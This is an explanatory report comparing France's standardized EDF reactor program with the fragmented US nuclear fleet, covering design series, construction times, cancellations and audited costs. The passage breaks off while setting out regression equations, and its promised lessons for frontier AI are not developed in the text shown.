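# France's standardized nuclear program and the fragmented US fleet: construction, cost, safety learning, and lessons for frontier AI

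## How were the French and US nuclear programs organized?

France gets a larger share of its electricity from nuclear power than any other country. Nearly all of that power comes from 58 reactors, two of them now closed, that the state-owned utility Électricité de France (EDF) built between 1971 and 1999. EDF worked with a single reactor manufacturer, Framatome, and repeated a small number of designs. The United States began earlier and built about twice as many reactors, but dozens of utilities ordered them, four main manufacturers supplied them, and about a dozen engineering firms designed the plants around them. Both countries used the same basic technology, which France licensed from an American company. Economists and engineers have therefore often compared the two to learn how industry concentration affects the speed, cost and safety of a hazardous technology. The same question has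 recently come up about artificial intelligence, where a handful of companies train the most capable models.

### Reactors, firms and measures

A nuclear plant boils water to turn a turbine, as a coal plant does, but its heat comes from fission. Thin rods in the reactor core hold pellets of slightly enriched uranium, whose atoms split and release energy and neutrons that split more atoms. Nearly all the reactors discussed here are light-water reactors, in which ordinary water carries away the heat and slows the neutrons so that the reaction continues. In a boiling-water reactor, the water boils inside the reactor vessel and the steam goes straight to the turbine. In a pressurized-water reactor, high pressure keeps the water in the core liquid. This water passes through a steam generator, a large heat exchanger, where it boils a separate circuit of water whose steam drives the turbine. A pump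 and a steam generator form a loop, and a manufacturer can make a bigger reactor by adding loops.

The fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, at first several percent of full power. Every plant therefore needs backup cooling in case the normal cooling fails, and a containment building to hold radioactive material if the fuel is damaged. Two plants with the same reactor can differ considerably in these systems because different firms may have designed them.

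Four kinds of organization take part in a reactor project. The vendor designs and supplies the reactor, including its core, vessel, primary cooling circuit and protection system. The architect-engineer designs everything around the reactor, such as the piping, the wiring, the control room and usually the containment, and often manages construction too. The utility orders the plant, pays for it and runs it. The regulator licenses and inspects it. In the United States the regulator was the Atomic Energy Commission until 1975 and has been the Nuclear Regulatory Commission since. In France at that time it was a service within the Ministry of Industry. *Nuclear Powerplant Standardization* (1981), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, put the reactor system at about 10 percent of the investment in a plant and the part designed by the architect-engineer at the other 90 percent.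 A country could therefore buy every reactor from one vendor and still end up with plants that had little in common.

Comparisons of the two programs use measures such as construction time and overnight cost. Construction time, or lead time, runs from the official start of construction, normally the first concrete for the reactor building, to the first connection to the grid. Overnight cost excludes interest, as if the plant had been built in one night, and analysts usually divide it by the plant's capacity to get a cost per kilowatt. The exclusion matters because slow projects incur much more interest. If a utility spends its money evenly and borrows at 5 percent, interest adds about 13 percent to the bill over five years of building and about 29 percent over ten. Time and cost also affect each other, so Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel's *Nuclear reactors' construction costs* estimates the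 two jointly for France and the United States.

Capacity factor is the electricity an operating plant produced in a year divided by what it would have produced at full power for all 8,760 hours. A 1,000-megawatt plant that generates 7 terawatt-hours in a year has a capacity factor of about 80 percent. Learning by doing is the improvement in cost, speed or performance that comes with accumulated experience. Economists often express it as the percentage by which cost falls each time the number built doubles, so at a learning rate of 10 percent the eighth unit would cost about 73 percent as much as the first. The measured rate depends on whose experience one counts, because a vendor's tenth reactor may be the utility's first, as was often the case in the United States.

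### France

The French program began with a dispute over which reactor to build. The Commissariat à l'énergie atomique (CEA), the state atomic energy agency founded in 1945, had developed reactors that ran on natural uranium and used graphite to slow the neutrons and gas to carry away the heat. These suited France, which wanted plutonium for weapons and had little capacity to enrich uranium. EDF, which had to produce electricity at a reasonable price, adopted them cautiously. Grubler (2009), in *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000*, counted only three commercial units by 1969, totaling 1.2 gigawatts. EDF wanted the larger light-water reactors that American firms were selling.

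France already had a supplier of pressurized-water reactors, Framatome. The American manufacturer Westinghouse and several French and Belgian industrial firms had founded it in 1958, with four engineers, to sell Westinghouse's design in France. Framatome built one of these reactors at Chooz, near the Belgian border, in the 1960s. Charles de Gaulle's government did not want to base a national program on an American design, and the matter stayed open until he left office in April 1969. His successor, Georges Pompidou, abandoned the gas-graphite line late that year (Grubler dates the decision to 1970). Supporters of the two designs had fought over the question in the PEON commission, an advisory body of parties with an interest in nuclear electricity, whose choices the government generally endorsed.

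To keep its suppliers in competition, EDF initially ordered six pressurized-water reactors of the Westinghouse type and two boiling-water reactors under a General Electric license held in France by the Compagnie Générale d'Électricité. Only in 1975 and 1976 did EDF drop the boiling-water option and settle on Framatome alone. EDF therefore chose a single French vendor after ordering had begun, though later accounts tend to treat this arrangement as the starting point.

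Oil prices rose steeply in late 1973, when oil-fired stations supplied a large part of French electricity, and France expanded its nuclear plans in response. On 6 March 1974 Prime Minister Pierre Messmer announced that EDF would order about 13 gigawatts of reactors within two years. France then had about 3 gigawatts of nuclear capacity of all kinds. The government held no parliamentary debate on the plan. Messmer mostly made an existing policy a national priority. Grubler stresses that the engineers who ran French energy policy had agreed on a large expansion before the crisis, and EDF had already ordered six pressurized-water reactors between 1970 and 1973. The engineers' demand forecasts were far too high. The PEON commission expected France to use 750 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2000, but it used about 430.

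Sources seem to disagree about how much the French public resisted nuclear power. *The French Pressurized Water Reactor Program* (Grubler, 2012) describes an "effective absence of any public opposition". But according to Resources' *French Lessons*, French opinion in the mid-1970s was even more hostile to nuclear power than American opinion. Grubler's earlier study also records protests that grew between 1975 and 1977, then faded after demonstrations turned violent and people saw that nothing would move the government. The accounts are consistent if "absence" means that the opposition had no effect. French opponents had few venues where they could delay a plant.

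The decision-makers knew one another well. France recruits many senior officials from small corps of state engineers, most of whom trained at the École Polytechnique. *Political Designs*, a history of reactors and national policy in postwar France, describes how these engineers returned to power after 1945 in the ministries and at the head of nationalized industries such as EDF. Grubler found that members of the Corps des Mines were prevalent in the government and the CEA, and members of the Corps des Ponts in EDF's construction departments. These engineers moved between institutions during their careers, which helped the CEA and EDF settle disputes that might otherwise have lasted years.

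EDF did work itself that American utilities usually hired other firms to do. According to *Plant standardization*, a mid-1980s conference paper on the French experience, EDF was the architect-engineer, project manager, owner and operator of its plants. It bought all its reactor systems from one supplier and its turbines and generators from another, and it ordered four to six units every year between 1974 and 1980. It aimed to concentrate design and testing effort on the first units of each group. EDF had already been standardizing its coal and oil stations since 1948.

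French reactors built to one design form a series, or "palier", and EDF tried not to change the design within a series. Marcel Boiteux, who ran the company through most of the expansion, recalled telling engineers who proposed a clever improvement, "this will be for the next series, but right now, we change nothing". The rule let EDF build the same plant repeatedly, while improvements could wait for the next bulk order. The table lists the resulting series, with numbers and dates from Grubler.

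| Series | Reactors | Net size (MW) | Built | Origin of the design | Sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 | 6 | 900 | 1971–1979 | Westinghouse license | Bugey, Fessenheim |
| CP1 | 18 | 900 | 1974–1985 | As CP0, with changes | Blayais, Dampierre, Gravelines, Tricastin |
| CP2 | 10 | 900 | 1976–1987 | As CP1, with changes | Chinon, Cruas, Saint-Laurent |
| P4 | 8 | 1,300 | 1977–1986 | Westinghouse license | Flamanville, Paluel, Saint-Alban |
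| P'4 | 12 | 1,300 | 1979–1993 | P4 with more French design | Belleville, Cattenom, Golfech, Nogent, Penly |
| N4 | 4 | 1,500 | 1984–1999 | New French design | Chooz, Civaux |
| Total | 58 | | | | 19 sites |

The first 34 reactors, in the CP0, CP1 and CP2 series, were modeled on two American plants, first Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania and then North Anna in Virginia. EDF moved to 1,300 megawatts because it expected larger units to cost less per kilowatt, and it based the new design on another American plant, South Texas. In 1976 Westinghouse agreed to sell its 45 percent stake in Framatome to the CEA and the engineering company Creusot-Loire, though it continued to collect royalties. The P'4 series replaced more of the American design, and the N4 series was meant to end the dependence on American technology.

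French officials justified this move by the lessons of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, and by exports, which at first required American approval under the license. Grubler doubts these were the main reasons. He thinks it more plausible that the CEA, having lost the argument over gas-graphite reactors, wanted to lead the country's reactor technology again. He does not document this interpretation, but the export record does not support the official explanation, since France sold nine reactors abroad, all of the 900-megawatt type and none of them N4s.

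Reactor orders slowed after 1981. François Mitterrand had promised during his presidential campaign to reconsider the program, but after he won, parliament kept most of it following a two-day debate. Surplus capacity then led the government to cut planned orders from nine to six units in 1982 and 1983 and later to about two a year. After 1986, EDF ordered only two more reactors, both N4s. Money was also a concern because EDF had borrowed heavily, and its debt passed 100 billion francs around 1980. The American magazine Invention & Technology wrongly reported that yearly grants from the state budget had paid for the plants and so avoided interest. Framatome needed new owners after Creusot-Loire went bankrupt in 1984 for reasons that had little to do with reactors.

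### The United States

American utilities bought their first large light-water reactors under turnkey contracts, in which the vendor delivered a complete working plant at a fixed price. General Electric began offering these contracts in 1963, when a New Jersey utility ordered the Oyster Creek plant, and Westinghouse followed. The vendors hoped to open a market and lost heavily on the dozen or so plants they sold this way. They stopped making such offers after a few years, but by then the prices had helped persuade utilities that nuclear power was cheap. One company was responsible for the whole of each turnkey project, but in later projects more than one company shared that responsibility.

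According to the Office of Technology Assessment, a utility that needed capacity at the time hired an architect-engineer to compare the options, took fixed-price bids from vendors for the reactor system, and hired an engineering firm, usually the same one, to design the rest of the plant. A construction company, often that same firm, built the plant. The engineers and builders worked for their costs plus a fee because nobody could predict how much work there would be. Some large utilities, including Duke Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority, did their own engineering and construction. Their approach was closest to EDF's, though on a far smaller scale.

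Construction usually started when the design was about 15 percent complete. The regulator issued a construction permit first and an operating license later, and safety requirements changed in between. Even plants that their owners had intended as copies ended up different when construction started a few years apart.

US utilities ordered reactors in two waves, one in 1966 and 1967 and a larger one in the early 1970s that peaked at about forty in 1973. Then growth in electricity demand slowed, interest rates rose and costs kept climbing. Utilities cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973 and many ordered earlier. The Office of Technology Assessment reproduced the government's count from May 1980, when utilities were still cancelling orders.

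| Vendor | Reactor type | Operating | Under construction | On order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westinghouse | Pressurized water | 27 | 38 | 3 |
| General Electric | Boiling water | 24 | 28 | 7 |
| Combustion Engineering | Pressurized water | 8 | 15 | 6 |
| Babcock & Wilcox | Pressurized water | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| Other | | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 71 | 89 | 19 |

Only about half of the 108 reactors then under construction or on order went into service. Over the whole period, American utilities cancelled more than a hundred reactors, nearly as many as they completed. In 1984 the same congressional office, in *Nuclear Power in an Age of Uncertainty*, advised vendors and engineering firms to prepare for three to five years without a new order and perhaps five more with very few. The next order came about thirty years after the last one, which was placed in 1978.

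The US regulator saw the problems with variety early. In March 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission announced a policy to encourage standard plants. Over the following years the regulator offered several routes, including advance review of a reference design and permission to copy a plant that already had its permit. Vendors and architect-engineers submitted standard designs, but by 1981 the program had saved only a little time and effort, and few buyers were left to use it. The regulator could review a standard design, but it did not buy plants and could not make dozens of utilities choose the same one.

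### How many designs?

Invention & Technology summed up the popular contrast by saying that France had in effect built the same three plants over and over, while each American utility worked with its own builder and architect-engineer, often on a custom design. There is truth in this, but claims about "one French design" and "a hundred American ones" usually count different things, and the count for either country changes a good deal with the unit chosen.

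The number of designs in the US fleet depends on how they are counted. There were two reactor types, boiling-water and pressurized-water, and four vendors. By 1981 each vendor had settled on roughly one basic reactor system, which varied little from one order to the next. Westinghouse sold its system with two, three or four loops, while Combustion Engineering and Babcock & Wilcox kept to two loops and changed the size of the pumps and steam generators. Containments also varied, and General Electric's boiling-water plants alone came with three successive types. A dozen architect-engineering firms and four vendors allowed 48 possible pairings, of which the industry used only some. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that owners had custom-designed and custom-built all but a handful of the 72 plants then licensed.

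Much of the variety among US plants arose outside the reactor, even when plants shared a reactor vendor and an architect-engineer. One example is the auxiliary feedwater system, which supplies water to the steam generators when the normal supply fails. The congressional office listed this system for seven plants with Combustion Engineering reactors, and only one of the seven systems started automatically. Bechtel, the architect-engineer at four of the plants, used three arrangements of pumps: one steam-driven and one electric at Arkansas Nuclear One and Palisades, two steam-driven at Calvert Cliffs, and one steam-driven and two electric at Millstone.

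The word "custom" can also mislead if it suggests that engineers designed each American plant from scratch. The American Nuclear Society's *Project 81* calls it a myth that every plant was unique, because established architect-engineers worked from standard drawings and altered them for each customer, site and vendor. This does not contradict the congressional finding, since a plant built from a standard drawing with many changes is no longer a copy.

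A few US utilities tried to order identical plants. In the SNUPPS project, five utilities planned five identical units in four states but finished two, Callaway in Missouri and Wolf Creek in Kansas. Duke Power planned its Catawba station in South Carolina as a copy of its two-unit McGuire station in North Carolina. But environmental rules required cooling towers at Catawba, the nuclear regulator asked for a change to the system that removes heat after shutdown, and industry standards for pumps and valves changed during design. Catawba's two units had a capacity of 1,145 megawatts each, compared with 1,180 for McGuire's.

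France had one utility, EDF, which was also the only architect-engineer. One vendor, Framatome, supplied the reactors for all 58 units, all of the pressurized-water type. Alsthom emerged from the mergers of the 1970s as the supplier of turbines and generators. Framatome therefore never built French plants alone, and much of their similarity came from EDF's drawings.

The French plants came in three sizes and six series, and the most common series, CP1, accounts for fewer than a third of the reactors. Differences between the series range from modest to large. The CP1 and CP2 plants have an additional cooling circuit in the emergency system that sprays water into the containment, which CP0 plants lack. CP1 reactors share turbine halls in pairs, while each CP2 reactor has its own. The 900-megawatt plants have three-loop reactors and a single concrete containment wall with a steel lining, while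 the 1,300-megawatt plants have four-loop reactors and a double wall without a lining. EDF also had to fit each plant to its site. Of the 58 reactors, 18 are on the coast and use seawater for cooling, while the others depend on rivers, many of them with cooling towers.

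## Did France build its reactors faster?

On average, France took almost three years less than the United States to build a reactor. But at its peak, France added no more capacity per year than the United States. The United States had also built its earliest plants as quickly as any in France.

### Time to build one reactor

France's 58 reactors took 76 months to build on average, according to Grubler's calculations from the International Atomic Energy Agency's reactor database. He gives an American average of 108 months, based on the 99 reactors in Koomey and Hultman's *A reactor-level analysis of busbar costs for US nuclear plants, 1970-2005* (2007). EDF finished 55 percent of its reactors in under six years and 76 percent in under seven, while only about a third of the American reactors took less than seven.

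Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel report nearly the same averages in *Nuclear reactors' construction costs*, 6.45 years for France and 9.27 for the United States. American construction times ranged from 5 years at Vermont Yankee to 23.3 at Watts Bar 1 in Tennessee. Reactor size does not explain why France was faster, because the French reactors were slightly larger on average.

| Reactors | Number | Mean construction time (months) |
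|---|---|---|
| CP0 | 6 | 63 |
| CP1 | 18 | 65 |
| CP2 | 10 | 67 |
| P4 | 8 | 78 |
| P'4 | 12 | 90 |
| N4 | 4 | 126 |
| All French | 58 | 76 |
| US sample | 99 | 108 |

French reactors took longer to build with every series. Construction times rose slightly across the 34 reactors of 900 megawatts and steeply after that, and an N4 reactor took longer than the average American one. Construction time is measured only to the first grid connection, so it understates how long the N4 reactors took to enter service. At Chooz, EDF needed 12 years to reach the first chain reaction and another three or four to reach commercial operation.

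Part of the increase came from size. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel estimate that a reactor 10 percent larger takes 1 to 4 percent longer to build, depending on which countries they include. The step from 900 to 1,330 megawatts should therefore have added 5 to 17 percent to construction time. The P4 reactors took 16 percent longer than the CP2 reactors, so size could account for most of that difference. Size cannot explain why the P'4 reactors, which were no larger than the P4, took a year longer, or why the N4 reactors took almost twice as long as the CP2.

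Grubler blames two other changes. EDF gave up its rule against altering a proven design when it accepted more French engineering in the P'4 and an entirely new reactor in the N4. After the government cut orders in the early 1980s, EDF also spread the remaining work over more years to keep crews employed and preserve their skills. Boiteux, EDF's former head, confirmed this, but scholars still debate how much time it added. That is hard to tell from the data, because the reactors with the most new engineering were also the ones EDF was building when orders fell.

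American construction times started near France's but rose much further. According to *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, an essay from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, US plants completed in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months. By the late 1970s, the same reactor types routinely took 150 to 200 months. EDF's first series, at 63 months, was no faster than the early American plants, and its first reactor, at Fessenheim, was finished two years late. But France kept close to this pace for 34 reactors, while American projects slowed down.

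France benefited from starting its large program later, after American engineers had worked through some of the difficulties of the light-water reactor. James Jasper, a sociologist writing in the magazine Resources, points out that American companies in the late 1960s were building plants several times larger than any then in operation and had to make many refinements as they went.

### Capacity added per year and per head

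France connected about 50 gigawatts to the grid between 1980 and 1990, three quarters of its program, or about 5 gigawatts a year. The United States added capacity at about the same rate. It had 71 reactors in operation in May 1980, and by December 1988, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress, 110 plants had operating licenses. At roughly 1,100 megawatts each, the additional 39 plants come to about 43 gigawatts in less than nine years.

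American companies could match the French total with slower projects because they had many more under way at once. But France had about 55 million people and the United States about 230 million, so France added more than four times as much nuclear capacity per head. The French program was exceptionally fast relative to the country's population, both because France chose to order five or six reactors a year for a medium-sized country and because work on each site was fast.

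If American utilities had completed every reactor they ordered, the United States would have had roughly as much nuclear capacity per head as France. The US Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) lists 251 reactors ordered by the end of 1982, with a capacity of 246 gigawatts. Utilities placed 107 of those orders from 1972 to 1974, for almost twice the capacity of the entire French fleet.

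By the end of 1982, US utilities had cancelled 100 reactors, or 45 percent of the nuclear capacity they had ordered. Over the same period they cancelled only 39 fossil-fuel generating units. They had not yet applied for construction permits for 29 of the cancelled reactors, and only 18 were under construction, none more than 27 percent complete. The utilities had still spent about $10 billion on the cancelled reactors.

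Later cancellations came at a more advanced stage. In 1984 the Tennessee Valley Authority abandoned two reactors at Yellow Creek in Mississippi that were about 30 percent complete, according to Power Magazine. The cover of a 1984 nuclear report by OTA, the congressional technology office, showed a reactor in Washington State that its owners had deferred indefinitely at 60 percent complete, after spending $2.1 billion. Even Duke Power, which engineered its own plants as EDF did, gave up three reactors at its Cherokee site in South Carolina in 1982 and 1983. All three had construction permits, according to records of the NRC, the federal regulator.

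Average construction times count only finished reactors, and many of the worst American projects never reached the grid. France completed nearly every reactor it started in this period, so its average includes its failures, such as the N4s. The American record is therefore somewhat worse than the 108-month average suggests.

### What slowed American construction

GAO's *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980) lists five main reasons why power plants of all kinds were delayed or cancelled: slower growth in demand since 1974, difficulty raising money, slow and uncoordinated regulation, doubts about the future of nuclear power, and construction problems (shortages of materials and skilled workers, and low productivity).

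The Energy Information Administration tried to count how often such reasons applied. For each of the 100 cancelled reactors, its contractor took the reasons from state regulators' decisions or asked the utility directly. It recorded lower demand forecasts for 52 reactors, financial constraints for 44, regulatory changes for 38, and a loss of nuclear power's cost advantage for 18. These counts are weak evidence about causes because most reactors had more than one recorded reason, utilities supplied much of the information, and a reason for abandoning one plant may not explain why another took twelve years to build. Estimates of the effect on construction time exist for only some of the causes.

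US safety and environmental requirements expanded quickly after 1971, while reactors were under construction. That year, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal appeals court ruled that the regulator had to examine each plant's environmental effects and the alternatives to it before granting a license. The regulator also issued new standards after operating experience with larger reactors revealed unforeseen problems. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel cite a count by the analyst Mark Cooper, in which the number of safety guidelines rose from 3 in 1970 to 143 in 1978. They present this growth as a consequence of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, though all of it came before the accident.

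American builders were especially exposed to new rules because they usually broke ground with only a small part of the design complete. A new requirement could force them to redraw plans or refit parts of the plant they had already built. But a count of guidelines does not show how many months each one added to construction, and no utility in the federal study gave regulation as its only reason for cancelling a reactor.

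Jasper thinks regulators get too much of the blame for costly delays. Citing the Office of Technology Assessment's 1984 report, he argues that poor management and construction work caused far more of the delay than regulators or protesters did. He notes that Commonwealth Edison of Chicago, Duke Power, and Florida Power and Light built plants almost as cheaply as the French. All three worked under the same federal rules as other US utilities, so the rules alone probably don't explain the others' higher costs.

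After the Three Mile Island accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued no operating licenses for ten months. It then required approved evacuation plans before licensing a plant, and follow-up studies led to further standards that delayed reactors still under construction. AEI's essay shows construction times of roughly 13 to 17 years for reactors under construction at the time of the accident.

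The accident is the best-measured of the causes. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel estimate that it lengthened American construction by about 31 percent, after allowing for reactor size, expected demand and the mix of designs under construction. At that rate, a seven-year build would have taken a little over nine years. They found no measurable effect in France. When they repeated the analysis with six countries, the American effect rose to about 54 percent, and reactors outside the United States took about 15 percent longer. The direction of the effect is clear, but its size is uncertain. Neither estimate accounts for the very high interest rates and weak utility finances of the early 1980s, which probably caused some of the delay attributed to the accident.

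Until 1972, the regional councils that coordinate American power grids expected peak demand to grow by about 7 percent a year or more, a rate that doubles demand every ten years. Their forecasts fell almost every year after the 1973 oil embargo, and by 1982 they expected growth of between 1.8 and 4.2 percent. As the forecasts began to fall, utilities deferred about half of all nuclear projects in the second half of 1974, involving 70 reactor contracts, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*.

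Some of the delay in American construction was deliberate. Jasper writes that utilities often slowed work because they were unsure they would need the plant, while publicly blaming regulators, and that delay was in many cases cheaper than finishing an unnecessary plant. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel also find a link between demand and delay, estimating that construction takes about 14 percent longer when expected growth in demand falls by a tenth, say from 4 percent a year to 3.6. However, they use a single figure for expected demand growth for all of a country's reactors at a given time. Demand slowed in the same years that rules multiplied and money became scarce, so some of the delay they attribute to demand may have had other causes.

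EDF kept finishing reactors despite its own surplus, and typically exported about 77 terawatt-hours a year, a fifth of its nuclear output. Construction times in the 1980s were short partly because EDF built plants that a utility more sensitive to demand would have postponed.

**Utility finances.** Most American utilities belonged to private investors, and state commissions set their prices. A utility generally could not charge customers for a new plant until the plant produced electricity. Until then, it recorded the cost of financing the project as income to collect later, which raised its reported earnings but brought in no cash. The more reactors it had under construction, and the longer they took, the more it had to borrow or raise from shareholders.

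Financing construction became difficult for US utilities in the 1970s. According to the Energy Information Administration, private utilities raised 30 percent of their capital from outside in 1965 and 53 percent in 1980. In a sample of 73 companies, the share with bond ratings above Baa, the lowest investment-grade rating, fell from 89 to 37 percent. Utility shares fell from 2.3 times book value to 0.7 times. Selling new shares at that price reduced the value of existing ones, so managers had good reason to cut construction spending. But slowing a project to save cash meant paying interest on it for longer.

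Nobody has estimated how many months were lost to financial pressure. The evidence consists of financial figures and the reasons that utilities gave. Private companies owned 88 of the 100 cancelled reactors, compared with three-quarters of American generating capacity, and they named lack of capital as the sole reason for only five of the cancellations. EDF's debt was almost twice its annual turnover in the early 1980s, but as a state company it had no share price to protect, and it kept building.

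## Did repeating the same design make reactors cheaper?

French reactors became more expensive per kilowatt as the program went on, even though EDF repeated its designs. Economists disagree about how much, with one estimate putting the last reactors at about 3.5 times the cost of the first and another at 1.5 times. If the higher estimate is right, any savings from repeating designs were small compared with the other changes that raised costs, but the lower estimate means the savings could have been larger.

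### French costs, estimated and recorded

EDF kept its construction costs confidential while it was building the fleet. Academics had to rely on anecdotes or foreign estimates until 2000, when the government published a study that Prime Minister Lionel Jospin had commissioned the year before. The study gave EDF's total spending on reactors for each year but no costs for individual reactors, so Grubler estimated those from the yearly totals.

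He knew when EDF had started and finished each reactor, and he assumed that spending on a reactor rose to a peak during construction and then fell. From this he estimated what fraction of each reactor EDF had built in a given year. If EDF completed a fifth of each of four 900-megawatt reactors in a year, for example, it would have built the equivalent of 720 megawatts. Spending of 3.6 billion francs that year would then mean a cost of 5,000 francs per kilowatt.

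Grubler repeated the calculation 24 times with different spending data, completion dates and spending patterns. In his preferred version, the cost rises from about 4,200 francs per kilowatt in 1974, in 1998 prices, to 7,000 in 1984, 10,000 in 1990 and 14,500 for the N4 reactors. Across all versions, the N4s cost between 3 and 4.2 times as much as the first reactors. He called this "negative learning" because costs rose as EDF gained experience.

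The method works best for years when EDF was building a lot. Before 1974 and after 1990, it built the equivalent of only 100 to 200 megawatts a year, so a small error in the amount or timing of spending greatly changes the estimated cost per kilowatt. Grubler therefore replaced the yearly results after 1990 with a single average, which he treated as the cost of the N4s. Much of the estimated rise in cost depends on that average.

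France's national audit office, the Cour des comptes, published better data in *Les coûts de la filière électronucléaire* (2012). The report lists construction costs for all 58 reactors, grouped in 29 pairs because EDF built most of them two at a time. The figures come from EDF's records of spending between 1969 and 2004, which total 72.9 billion euros in 2010 prices. The auditors could not reconcile these records with EDF's published accounts because the company's accounting rules had changed too much. But the records agreed with old internal documents, and the auditors considered them the best evidence available.

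The table shows costs in 2010 euros per kilowatt, with averages calculated from the auditors' figures. In each series, the first and last pairs are the first and last to enter commercial operation.

| Series | Pairs | Average cost | First pair | Last pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 | 3 | 874 | 836 | 899 |
| CP1 | 9 | 1,066 | 1,172 | 1,093 |
| CP2 | 5 | 1,124 | 1,120 | 1,119 |
| P4 | 4 | 1,276 | 1,531 | 1,287 |
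| P'4 | 6 | 1,219 | 1,358 | 1,246 |
| N4 | 2 | 1,442 | 1,635 | 1,251 |
| All | 29 | 1,166 | | |

*Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012) compares these figures with Grubler's estimates, which were close for the early reactors but too high for the later ones. The paper estimates that costs rose by a factor of 1.5 from the first pair of reactors, at Fessenheim, to the last, at Civaux.

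That factor is at the low end of the range the auditors' figures support, because Civaux was much cheaper than Chooz, the other N4 pair. From Fessenheim to Chooz, costs almost doubled. Grubler's N4 figure is an average, so it is fairer to compare the CP0 and N4 averages, which gives a factor of 1.65.

The audited costs also exclude engineering and the expense of preparing a plant for operation, as Dessus (2013) noted in *L'EPR*. EDF later supplied these costs to Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel for *Nuclear reactors' construction costs*. Including them raises the cost of the third and fourth reactors at Tricastin, the cheapest pair in the audit, from about 820 to 920 euros per kilowatt, and the cost of Chooz, the most expensive, from 1,635 to 2,200. The ratio between the two pairs rises from 2.0 to 2.4, probably because a new design needs far more engineering than a repeated one.

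Another part of the disagreement comes from interest during construction, which Grubler's spending totals include and the auditors' pair-by-pair costs do not. The N4s took about twice as long to build as the early reactors, so interest at 5 percent would have added about 31 percent to their costs, compared with 14 percent for the CP0s. Adding interest raises the cost ratio between Chooz and Tricastin to about 2.7, so even the widest gap between any two French pairs is below 3.5.

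The sources mostly agree on costs up to the mid-1980s, then diverge. Grubler cites a contemporary French figure of a 50 percent real increase between 1974 and 1984, and the audited cost of the P4 reactors is 46 percent above that of the CP0s. In Grubler's figures, costs rise by another 43 percent between 1984 and 1990, but the audited cost of the P'4 reactors, most of which EDF was building in those years, is 4 percent below that of the P4s. This weakens his argument that replacing American engineering with French engineering in the P'4 drove costs up, though the argument fits the N4 much better.

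Grubler also suspects that rising costs are inherent in the technology. In his view, as companies build and run more reactors, they discover problems and add systems to deal with them, which makes plants more complex and expensive. He doubts that safety explains much of the French increase, since he thinks other motives drove the changes in design. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque give safety more weight. They found that reactors with fewer unplanned outages and automatic shutdowns had cost more to build. But newer reactors in each series did better on both measures, so good performance may partly reflect a later construction date.

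### Did costs fall within a series?

The effect of repetition is hard to separate from other influences on cost using French data alone. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque tried to explain the cost of the 29 pairs using their size, construction time, two measures of operating performance, and three counts of the reactors EDF had already completed (in total, of the same size, and of the same series). Reactor size and the total number completed rose together, with a correlation of 0.87. In an ordinary regression on all seven variables, none had a statistically significant effect.

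They then used principal component regression, which combines overlapping variables into a few composites and discards those that capture the least variation. They kept two of the seven composites, which together captured about three quarters of the variation. In this regression, each earlier reactor of the same size lowered cost per kilowatt by about 0.5 percent, and each earlier reactor of the same series lowered it by about 0.6 percent. Each earlier reactor of any kind raised cost per kilowatt by 1.2 percent.

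A new reactor in the series under construction adds one to all three counts. The two savings and the increase nearly cancel, so cost rises by about 0.1 percent. By these estimates, repeating a design kept costs roughly level while the program as a whole became more expensive.

The result is fragile. In the paper's own test without the same-size count, the method kept only one composite variable, so every coefficient was a multiple of a single estimate and there was no separate evidence for learning. The costs in the paper's appendix also differ from the auditors' for about half of the pairs. For instance, the auditors give 822 euros per kilowatt for Tricastin 3 and 4 and 1,247 for Gravelines 1 and 2, but the appendix swaps these figures. Such errors do not change the factor of 1.5, because the figures for Fessenheim and Civaux are correct, but they could distort the estimate of learning,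 which depends on the order of costs within each series.

EDF built more than one pair of reactors at nine sites. According to audited figures, the second pair cost less per kilowatt than the first at eight of those sites, and the average saving across all nine was about 18 percent. At Paluel, the cost fell from 1,531 to 1,157 euros per kilowatt. The exception was Bugey, where the cost rose by less than 2 percent.

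Some of this saving probably reflects work that a site needs only once, such as access roads and harbor or river works, which EDF would have charged largely to the first pair. Savings also did not always last. The third pair at Gravelines entered service about four years after the second and cost 24 percent more. Crews that move from one pair to the next without a break may keep their skills better than crews that return after several years, but evidence from one site is not enough to establish this.

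Building larger reactors did not bring the savings EDF had hoped for. The 1,300-megawatt reactors cost 18 percent more per kilowatt than the 900-megawatt ones. *Revisiting the Costs Escalation Curse of Nuclear Power* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2015) associates a 1 percent increase in size with a 1.31 percent increase in cost, up from 1.05 percent in an earlier version. But EDF changed size and design at the same time, so French data cannot show which was responsible.

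### Comparing France with the United States

American costs rose far more than French ones. In Koomey and Hultman's data, which Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel converted to 2010 euros, they rose by a factor of 14, from about 600 euros per kilowatt for Turkey Point 3 in Florida, completed in 1972, to 8,500 in 1989 for Shoreham on Long Island. Shoreham was an extreme case, and Escobar Rangel and Lévêque found that costs rose by a factor of seven from the first American reactor to the last.

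Costs also varied widely among American reactors finished in the same year. Of those completed in 1986, Catawba 2 in South Carolina cost about 2,000 euros per kilowatt, while Hope Creek in New Jersey cost 6,250. In the audited French figures, the most expensive pair of reactors in the program cost twice as much as the cheapest pair.

(Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel print all these costs as euros per megawatt, but they plainly mean per kilowatt. At their average of 2,282 euros per megawatt, a 1,000-megawatt reactor would cost 2.3 million euros.)

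Their study combines 99 American reactors with the 29 French pairs, which makes 128 observations. It leaves out the early American turnkey plants. Two equations describe each project:

ln(cost) = a₀ + a₁ × ln(time) + a₂ × ln(experience) + a₃ × H + other factors

ln(time) = b₀ + b₁ × ln(demand growth) + b₂ × ln(experience) + b₃ × H + other factors

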